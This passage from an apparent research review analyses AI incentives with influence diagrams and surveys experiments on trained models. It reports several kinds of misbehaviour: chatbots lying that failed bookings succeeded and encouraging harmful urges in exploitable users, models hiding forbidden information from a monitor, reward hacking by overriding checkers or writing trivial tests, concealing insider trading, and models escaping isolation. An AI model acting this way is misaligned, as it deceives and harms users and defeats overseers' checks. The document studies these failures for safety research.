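In our example, polarising posts get clicks with probability 0.8 from the users they have made extreme and would get 0.6 from moderate ones, so the distance is 0.2. For calm posts, it is zero. If the designers subtract the distance once, polarising posts still score 0.6, compared with 0.5 for calm posts. If they subtract it twice, polarising posts score 0.4 and the system switches to calm ones. A large enough penalty can stop a by-product that the path-specific objective leaves in place. But it also gives the system a reason to keep users' opinions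 from changing, as Carey observed of impact penalties.

Carroll and colleagues tested the approach on simulated users. On their measure, a recommender trained for long-term engagement scored 35% worse than a short-sighted one, which scored 40% worse than one trained with a penalty. The approach requires designers to know how preferences produce choices. It also penalises some harmless changes, because no list of safe changes is complete.

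### Short-sighted training with far-sighted approval

Some forms of influence increase reward only later. Suppose a polarising post makes a moderate user extreme overnight. Moderate users click calm posts with probability 0.5 and polarising posts with probability 0.4, and extreme users click either with probability 0.8. Over two days, showing a moderate user a polarising post on the first day yields 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.2 expected clicks, while showing calm posts on both days yields 1.0. A system trained on the two-day total therefore learns to polarise users, while one trained only on each day's own clicks learns to show calm posts.

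Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, combine this kind of short-sighted training with an overseer's judgement about the future. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In each state $s_i$, training favours the action that maximises

$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves later prospects. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing how the action turned out. In the influence diagram, no path leads from the present action to a later reward that counts towards the objective. The agent therefore has a control incentive on the immediate result of its action, the immediate reward and the approval, but not on any later state or reward. An ordinary agent has control incentives on all the later ones too.

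This prevents the agent from learning plans in which one step sets up another, such as weakening a check and later benefiting from it. It doesn't prevent a single step from misleading the overseer. It also doesn't help with the recommender in our main example, because there the user's opinion changes before the click, within the same step.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method in three environments. In the first, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming task and then wrote code, which was scored on those tests. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on how thoroughly they checked the code. The researchers first prompted the model to program badly so that training had something to improve. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivial to pass. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly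 on separate, better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower and its code was better. This pattern held across ten training runs with each method.

In the second, the model summarised loan applications while a monitor checked the summaries, then made decisions from them. The information it was allowed to use indicated the rewarded decision 70% of the time, and forbidden information about the applicant always indicated it. The ordinarily trained model learned to pass the forbidden information through its summaries undetected, and changing that information changed its decisions. The MONA model scored about as well as possible without the forbidden information. The monitor's penalty seems to have had little effect, since the ordinarily trained model behaved in much the same way when the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty's sign. This was probably because the model tended not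 to mention the forbidden information even before training.

The third was a grid in which an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. If the agent blocks the camera with one box, it can collect the reward for both, which increases its total reward if it takes fewer than 100 extra steps. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to do this, and the MONA agent did not. However, the researchers computed the approval from a policy that already did the task properly. When they added noise to the approval, the MONA agent had to plan further ahead to do the task well, but even with a lot of noise, some planning horizons gave good performance without cheating.

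This approach requires approval to be independent of outcomes. In one version of the loan environment, approval depended on the result when a frozen model finished the task. The agent soon learned to write summaries that steered the frozen model, and the forbidden information affected decisions again.

With MONA, an agent can learn only plans whose value the overseer can foresee. An agent trained this way would have had difficulty learning a move that AlphaGo played in 2016, an example Farquhar and colleagues give, which top players first thought was a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues judged the method probably unnecessary for the systems of the time and recommended more monitoring instead. They also warned that a capable system trained against a monitor may learn to evade it.

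### Rewarding answers that nobody can check

An overseer who can't tell whether a plan is good might ask the agent. The problem of training an agent to report what it believes, including about facts hidden from its trainers, is called "eliciting latent knowledge". Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu set it out in 2021. Friedl, Ward and colleagues analyse it with influence diagrams in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026). The decision $D$ is the agent's answer to a question about a variable $Y$. An evaluator compares the answer with their own best guess $E$, and the utility depends on $D$ and $E$. If the evaluator can't observe $Y$, the utility can't depend on it directly.

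An answer is truthful if it matches $Y$. It is honest if it is the most probable value according to the agent's own model of the world $\mathcal{M}^A$, given what the agent observes:

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \geq \Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y = \hat y \mid \mathrm{pa}^D) \quad \text{for every } \hat y$$

An honest answer can be false, as when a football referee trusts a mistaken linesman. But if an agent observes enough to identify the right answer and is capable enough to use that information, its answers are honest exactly when they are true. An evaluator who could always recognise the truth, and rewarded it, would therefore reward such an agent for honesty.

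If an evaluator would make mistakes on some inputs outside training, a model may learn to predict the evaluator's judgments instead of reporting its own, even when all the training feedback is correct. Suppose engineers train a model to judge whether code is correct, and they label all the training data correctly. A model that reports its own best guess earns full reward, and so does one that predicts what the engineers would say. They differ only on code with a bug too subtle for the engineers to find, which the first model calls incorrect and the second calls correct. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method doesn't favor one agent over another when both perform equally well in training, it may produce the second model.

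Predictable mistakes in training make this problem worse. If the engineers always miss a recognisable kind of bug found in one in twenty pieces of code, an honest model that finds every bug earns 0.95 on average, while one that predicts the engineers' labels earns 1. Every agent that is optimal under all changes to the environment then gives the evaluator's answer. Random mistakes don't necessarily have this effect, because the agent can't learn to predict them.

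The impossibility result shows that such training can't guarantee honesty, but it doesn't estimate how often the training fails. It doesn't cover training methods that favour honest agents for some other reason, such as their simplicity, or methods whose feedback draws on the network's internal workings as well as its answers. The analysis assumes that the agent and its trainers describe the world with the same variables, and that the agent is never wrong about what it observes. The results about capable agents and predictable mistakes build on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so they require that the agent's answer not affect anything else that determines its utility. A recommender that changed users' opinions and also reported on them could violate that condition.

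The same reasoning applies to any objective, including the redesigned ones. With the original numbers, actual clicks and predicted clicks both favour polarising posts for every user. A network trained on predicted clicks could therefore learn to pursue actual clicks, and nothing in its training would reveal this. If outrage posts became available only after deployment, that network would start showing them, while one that had learned the intended goal would not.

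## What experiments on trained systems show

A diagram can show that the best policy for a training task would influence users, but training may not find that policy. Researchers have therefore built tasks with a known incentive, trained systems on them and observed what the systems learned. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, found that learners trained by ordinary gradient descent did not use an opportunity to make their own future data easier to predict, but could learn to do so when an outer training loop repeatedly replaced the worst performers with copies of the best. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, used an influence diagram to identify a recommender's incentive to change users' opinions, then trained a recommender that learned to polarise simulated users early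 on so that its later posts would succeed more reliably. A diagram of the task predicts this polarisation, but it would not distinguish the two training methods that Krueger and colleagues compared, because both faced the same task.

### Chatbots trained on users' ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn good ratings from simulated users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already received safety training. Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. After each round of conversations, the researchers updated the chatbot's weights, using the best-rated sixteenth as good examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as bad ones. They repeated this until the ratings stopped rising.

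They used about 128,000 different openings, divided among four kinds of conversation:

- In therapy conversations, users described a harmful urge, such as gambling or theft, and gave high ratings to replies that encouraged it.
- In booking conversations, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, table or room and always got an error message, which the user couldn't see.
- In advice conversations, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience and tended to rate the chatbot higher afterwards.
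- In political conversations, users asked questions that revealed their own views.

The chatbot learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds. It told users that failed bookings had succeeded, or questioned whether they really wanted the trip. It left out the risks when giving advice, and it agreed with even the most extreme political views. When a pharmacist with a gambling problem mentioned taking medication from work to sell, the chatbot called the plan clever and explained how to hide it. Training could have failed to produce this behaviour, because the method found better replies only by random sampling, and the best-rated replies went against the model's safety training. Harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

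A diagram would have shown that these results were possible. In the advice conversations, a path runs from the chatbot's message through the user's action to the later rating, just as the recommender's path runs from posts through opinions to clicks. The chatbot therefore has an instrumental control incentive on what the user does. In the booking conversations, it has one on what the user believes. In the therapy conversations, the user rates a single reply immediately, so gambling afterward can't affect the rating and is a side effect. The diagram could not have shown how quickly training would overcome the model's earlier safety training, or which tactics it would produce.

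### Finding the users who reward bad advice

Most real users would not reward a therapist for encouraging their addiction. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only some users giving high ratings for harmful encouragement. The chatbot was shown a short description of each user, which described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. Even when they made up only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

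The word "gullible" alone might have prompted this behaviour, so the researchers tried other cues, with half the users exploitable. In one version, the only difference was that exploitable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned the harmful behaviour faster than before. The researchers suggest that describing a user as gullible may have made the safety-trained model more careful. In another version, conversations with both kinds of user began identically, and the chatbot could tell the users apart only by how they responded later. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of those with other users.

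Incentive analysis predicts this use of colour. A user's favourite colour indicates which reply will get a high rating, so it has value of information, and an optimal chatbot will respond to it. The analysis also suggests that general safety tests missed the problem because they didn't contain the cues that triggered the behaviour. Scores on tests of flattery and toxic language often barely changed after training, and when only 2% of users were exploitable, the differences disappeared.

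A further experiment came close to testing adaptation. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations from the training data if it judged the chatbot's behaviour harmful. In the booking conversations, the retrained chatbot stopped claiming that bookings had succeeded and instead avoided bad ratings by talking users out of booking. This is good evidence that training was selecting for ratings and not for lies as such. It doesn't show that a chatbot already trained to lie would have changed tactics without retraining.

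Williams and colleagues also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before replying. It nearly always justified harmful advice as being for the user's own good, and quite often described deceiving the user for that purpose. The researchers do not treat this as proof of intention, because a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reaches its answer. They also needed a very extreme prompt to get detailed reasons.

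The study's main weakness is that all the users were simulated, and the researchers call parts of the set-up unrealistic. Conversations lasted only one or two turns, so the results provide little evidence about gradual changes in opinion. Training on conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to produce a clear increase in harm.

### Reward hacking in code and games

Reward hacking means earning a high measured reward without doing the intended task. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a preprint, studied this in three small Qwen models. The researchers fine-tuned the models on synthetic examples, then used reinforcement learning on tasks where a model could override the program that checked its answers. They measured hacking on HumanEval, a separate set of programming problems. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate was 3% before either stage of training and 38% after both. Rates rose for all three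 models, with a similar but weaker pattern on a harder set of problems.

A diagram of the training task predicts that the models would override the checker, because a path runs from the model's code through the checking program to the reward. It doesn't predict what they did on HumanEval, where they instead wrote code that contained the answers to the visible tests. *Countdown-Code* concludes that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit whatever was being measured.

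The comparison with the original models shows that the training increased hacking, but some of the hacking may also come from earlier training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), another preprint, avoids this problem by using models released in late 2024, before developers routinely used reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, so any hacking should come from the experiment's own training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is also from that period, which makes its rise from 3% to 38% easier to interpret.

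*Hack-Verifiable Environments*, a May 2026 preprint, tested five newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games. Most models hacked more often as the games got harder. Telling them to obey the rules reduced hacking but didn't eliminate it, and stressful prompts made little difference. When models kept memory between games, those that had started hacking tended to continue.

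Hacking gains more when honest play is less likely to win, so the increase can be predicted from the probabilities of winning, but not from the arrows in a diagram of such a game, which are the same at every level of difficulty. The effect of memory is harder to interpret. A model that reads about its earlier hacks might learn that they worked, or it might just continue the pattern in its record. Researchers could test this by editing the memory so that the same hacks appear to have failed.

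### Whether models use the abilities they have

A system can act on an incentive without making each decision for the sake of its effect, since training may have left it with habits that happen to earn reward. One sign that a system is pursuing a goal is that it uses its abilities whenever they would help. To test this, Everitt and colleagues applied their measure of the share of ability used to four tasks with three to five blocks:

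- Build the tallest possible tower of two blocks, using height measurements that are typically off by about 10%.
- Divide blocks of known height between two towers so that the towers are as equal as possible.
- Build those two towers, when one action in five goes wrong at random and irrelevant text sometimes interrupts.
- Do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

The experiments tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models scored below 1, the score for full use of their abilities, on at least some tasks, especially those that involved measuring. They often took too few measurements to know which blocks were tallest, even though they could estimate a block's height well when that was the whole task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest. They appeared to fall slightly short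 of 1 on the two tasks that required measuring, but the difference could have been due to chance.

Encouraging the models to try harder helped only a little. The preprint *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) likewise found that describing incentives in the prompt had no detectable effect on success in 240 runs with two models, though an experiment of that size could miss a modest effect.

A low score may not mean that a model lacks the goal, because combining several skills might itself be an ability that tests of the separate skills don't measure. The scores still matter for the adaptation test, because the proof that the test is correct assumes that an agent finds the best policy after every change. These models often failed to do their best with five blocks and unchanged rules, so a failure to adapt to a change wouldn't show that such a model was indifferent to the outcome. The study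 left out reasoning models because they often invented the environment's replies, and the models it tested are well behind those of late 2026.

### Changed mazes and internal maps

Arghal and colleagues also changed the environment in their grid experiments, in which GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square on a grid that it could see in full. They reflected, rotated or transposed the grid, or swapped the start and the goal. None of these changes significantly affected performance. A model with a simple habit, such as always heading right, would have failed when the goal moved to the left.

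Another experiment changed what an action could achieve. When a locked door blocked the way, the model collected the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model collected it in only 17% of runs. This suggests that it usually picked up the key in order to open the door. It still seemed to favour moving towards the key, though, since 75% of its mistaken moves in the grid without a door went in that direction. A third grid had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them. The model collected that key in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71% of runs with the key present and 76% without it. The model may favour keys because they usually matter in the games and stories described in its training data.

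Probes of the model's activations recovered a rough map of the grid, including the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. But a probe can find information that the model never uses.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, a preprint from October, investigated whether the same model acts on such information. They used probes to estimate $q$, the model's beliefs about its situation, and inferred from its choices a value $g$ for each situation it could reach. If action $a$ in situation $s$ leads to $T(s,a)$, and the model chose $a_t$, the belief-action gap is

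$$R = \max_a \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(T(s,a))] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim q}[g(T(s,a_t))]$$

The gap measures how much value the model lost, according to its estimated beliefs, by not choosing the best action. Over 3,194 decisions, the average gap was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 when it could reason first. The estimated beliefs became less precise after reasoning, so the improvement did not seem to come from a better map. However, the inferred values predicted the model's choices poorly. In new situations, they predicted 29% of actions before reasoning and 45% after it, compared with 25% for guessing among the four actions. Some of the gap may therefore reflect errors in the estimates.

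In another experiment, Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model's written reasoning at 240 points. At each point, they added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, then made the model answer immediately. In 201 cases, the action in the added sentence differed from the one the model eventually chose without interruption. The table shows how often the model switched to the action in the sentence, depending on the probability it gave to its eventual choice just before the interruption.

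| Probability of the eventual choice | Share of cases that switched |
|---|---|
| Below 0.7 | 100% |
| 0.7 to 0.85 | 92.5% |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 90.0% |
| 0.95 or more | 62.5% |

Adding a neutral sentence changed the preferred action in only 9.6% of cases, so the content of the added sentence mattered. Editing the activations directly, by pushing them in a direction associated with a particular action, produced that action in 3.6% of cases, no more often than pushing them in a random direction.

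The model's decision therefore depends strongly on its written reasoning. But the added sentence didn't change what any action would achieve, and the model couldn't check the claim before answering, so the experiment doesn't show that the model chooses actions because of their effects.

### Following information in the prompt

In the preprint *Causal state binding predicts action control in language agents*, Jia (2026) tested whether a model's actions follow the information that should decide them. The model chose one of six responses, such as option A, option B, a veto or a delay. Before each trial, Jia set the correct response based on a decisive piece of information in the prompt and hid the answer label from the model. Changing the decisive information should change the model's response, but changing irrelevant details should not.

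Jia's main benchmark covers 57,816 scored responses. In a separate test, Qwen2.5-32B had an accuracy of 0.998 when the prompt included the decisive information and 0.037 when Jia removed only that information. The model was therefore not guessing from the surrounding text or favouring common answers.

In a related experiment with two other models, the decisive information contained the code for the correct response, so a model could succeed by copying it. When Jia substituted information from an unrelated case, GPT-5.4-mini still followed the substituted information 96% of the time and Qwen3-Max 53% of the time. Neither experiment shows that a model was pursuing anything, because the responses had no consequences that it could have been trying to bring about. Jia explicitly draws no conclusions about agency or about the mechanism inside the model.

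### Whether a deceptive objective belongs to the model

Deception is the hardest case, because a false statement can look purposeful even when nobody chose it for its effect. In the preprint *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) argues that researchers often infer too much from such statements, and tests several of these inferences on two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

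In one experiment, researchers told models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE", then later asked which one they had chosen. The answers were spread across all ten options. Every run contained exactly the same text up to the later question, so each model was in the same state each time, and the varied answers can't reflect different earlier choices. When the prompt itself named the secret choice, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

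The random sampling that turns a model's probabilities into text can also produce a false answer. When Shkolnikov asked models questions about a log they could see, the usual sampling rule often excluded the false answer. When it didn't, about one answer in five was false, and in some of those cases the model had given the true answer a higher probability.

The strongest evidence of purpose came from a version of an earlier experiment in which a model plays a stock trader. The trader receives inside information, trades on it and is later asked whether it had any. In one condition, its manager already knows about the tip, so a denial can't hide it from her. In the other, she doesn't know. When she didn't know, Gemma's preference for concealing the tip was 33 percentage points higher and Qwen's was 13 points higher. This comparison resembles the test for subtractive intent, which removes an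 effect and checks whether the action becomes less attractive to the agent. The result depended heavily on wording. The differences for Gemma and Qwen were 59 and 25 points with positively framed questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively framed ones.

Shkolnikov then changed the payoffs. If Alpha conceals the tip to make money, telling it to maximise returns should make it more likely to conceal when concealment protects its gains, and less likely when concealment forfeits them. The instruction increased Gemma's concealment by 12 points in the first case and 3 points in the second, and Qwen's by 9 and 4 points. The effect shrank but didn't reverse, so pursuit of profit alone doesn't explain it. However, checks suggested that the models had not represented these payoffs reliably, and Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory.

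A final experiment compared giving the model only a motive with giving it both a motive and a strategy. One prompt told Alpha to preserve its gains and explained that admitting the tip would forfeit them. Another also told it to describe the trade as the result of public analysis. Adding this strategy, which the models could have worked out from the motive, increased the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen.

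Shkolnikov concludes that none of the designs tested shows that a deceptive objective is the model's own. The objective may have come from the prompt or the training data, or the surrounding software may have kept the model working towards it. Shkolnikov applies the same reasoning to a 2026 incident in which models in a cybersecurity test escaped isolation and broke into outside systems.

This is a strong objection to treating a role-play as evidence of a lasting goal, but as a general standard it may be impossible to meet. Shkolnikov argues that outside causes can always explain a model's behaviour, because training and inputs determine its responses, apart from random sampling. The same is true of the mouse, whose appetite for cheese comes from evolution and experience. If a goal belongs to a system only when nothing outside the system caused it, the mouse doesn't have one either. Kenton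 and colleagues define agents by whether their policy adapts, whatever the goal's origin. A designer worried about deception also has reason to care about objectives that come from training, since these may persist when the prompt changes.

### What a full adaptation test would add

In the full test, an experimenter changes what a system's actions achieve, then gives the system a chance to learn about the change. The table shows how fully each experiment on language models did this.

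| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Did this change what actions achieve? | How the model could adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues | which replies earned good ratings, and the cues about users | yes | retraining |
| *Countdown-Code* | the stage of training | no | training, but on other problems |
| *Hack-Verifiable Environments* | difficulty, instructions and memory | partly, through difficulty | reading the prompt and its memory |
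| Everitt and colleagues | whether measuring was the whole task or one part | no | during the task |
| Arghal and colleagues | the layout, the key and the door | yes | reading the grid |
| Okcu and colleagues | the written reasoning and activations | no | not at all, since it had to answer at once |
| Jia | the decisive information | no | reading the prompt |
| Shkolnikov | the manager's knowledge, the payoffs and the strategy supplied | yes | reading the prompt |

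Like the frozen recommender with its log of clicks, a model that reads about a change may just be applying the same rule to a new input. Telling the model that Amy knows about the tip changes what a denial can achieve, but it may also make an honest answer seem more natural in the story. Retraining avoids that problem. Of the retraining experiments in the table, however, only those by Williams and colleagues changed what actions achieve, and they did not systematically vary each link between reply and rating.

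The booking assistant could support a fuller test. Its reply affects whether the user believes the booking succeeded, and that belief affects the rating. Researchers could train it six times, once for each combination of error visibility and rating rule. The error message would be either hidden from users or visible, and ratings would rise when users believe the booking succeeded, fall when they believe this, or be random. If training produces lies because of their effect on ratings, the assistant should falsely claim success only when the error is hidden and belief in success raises the rating. If belief in success lowers the rating, it should report the failure.

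The random ratings would show whether the user's belief matters to the assistant for its own sake. When ratings are random, the choice of reply doesn't affect the rating, so training doesn't reward the assistant for abandoning the honest reports it started with. If hiding the error made a difference under the other ratings but not under random ones, the user's belief would matter to the assistant only as a means to a good rating.

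These six runs would show what training selects for, but the trained network might have learned only a habit of claiming success. To check this, researchers could freeze an assistant that had learned to lie, then tell it that the user can see the error message. As a control, they would also need to give it an irrelevant sentence of the same length. If the assistant stopped lying only when told that the user could see the error, this would be evidence that the network itself was lying to influence what the user believed.
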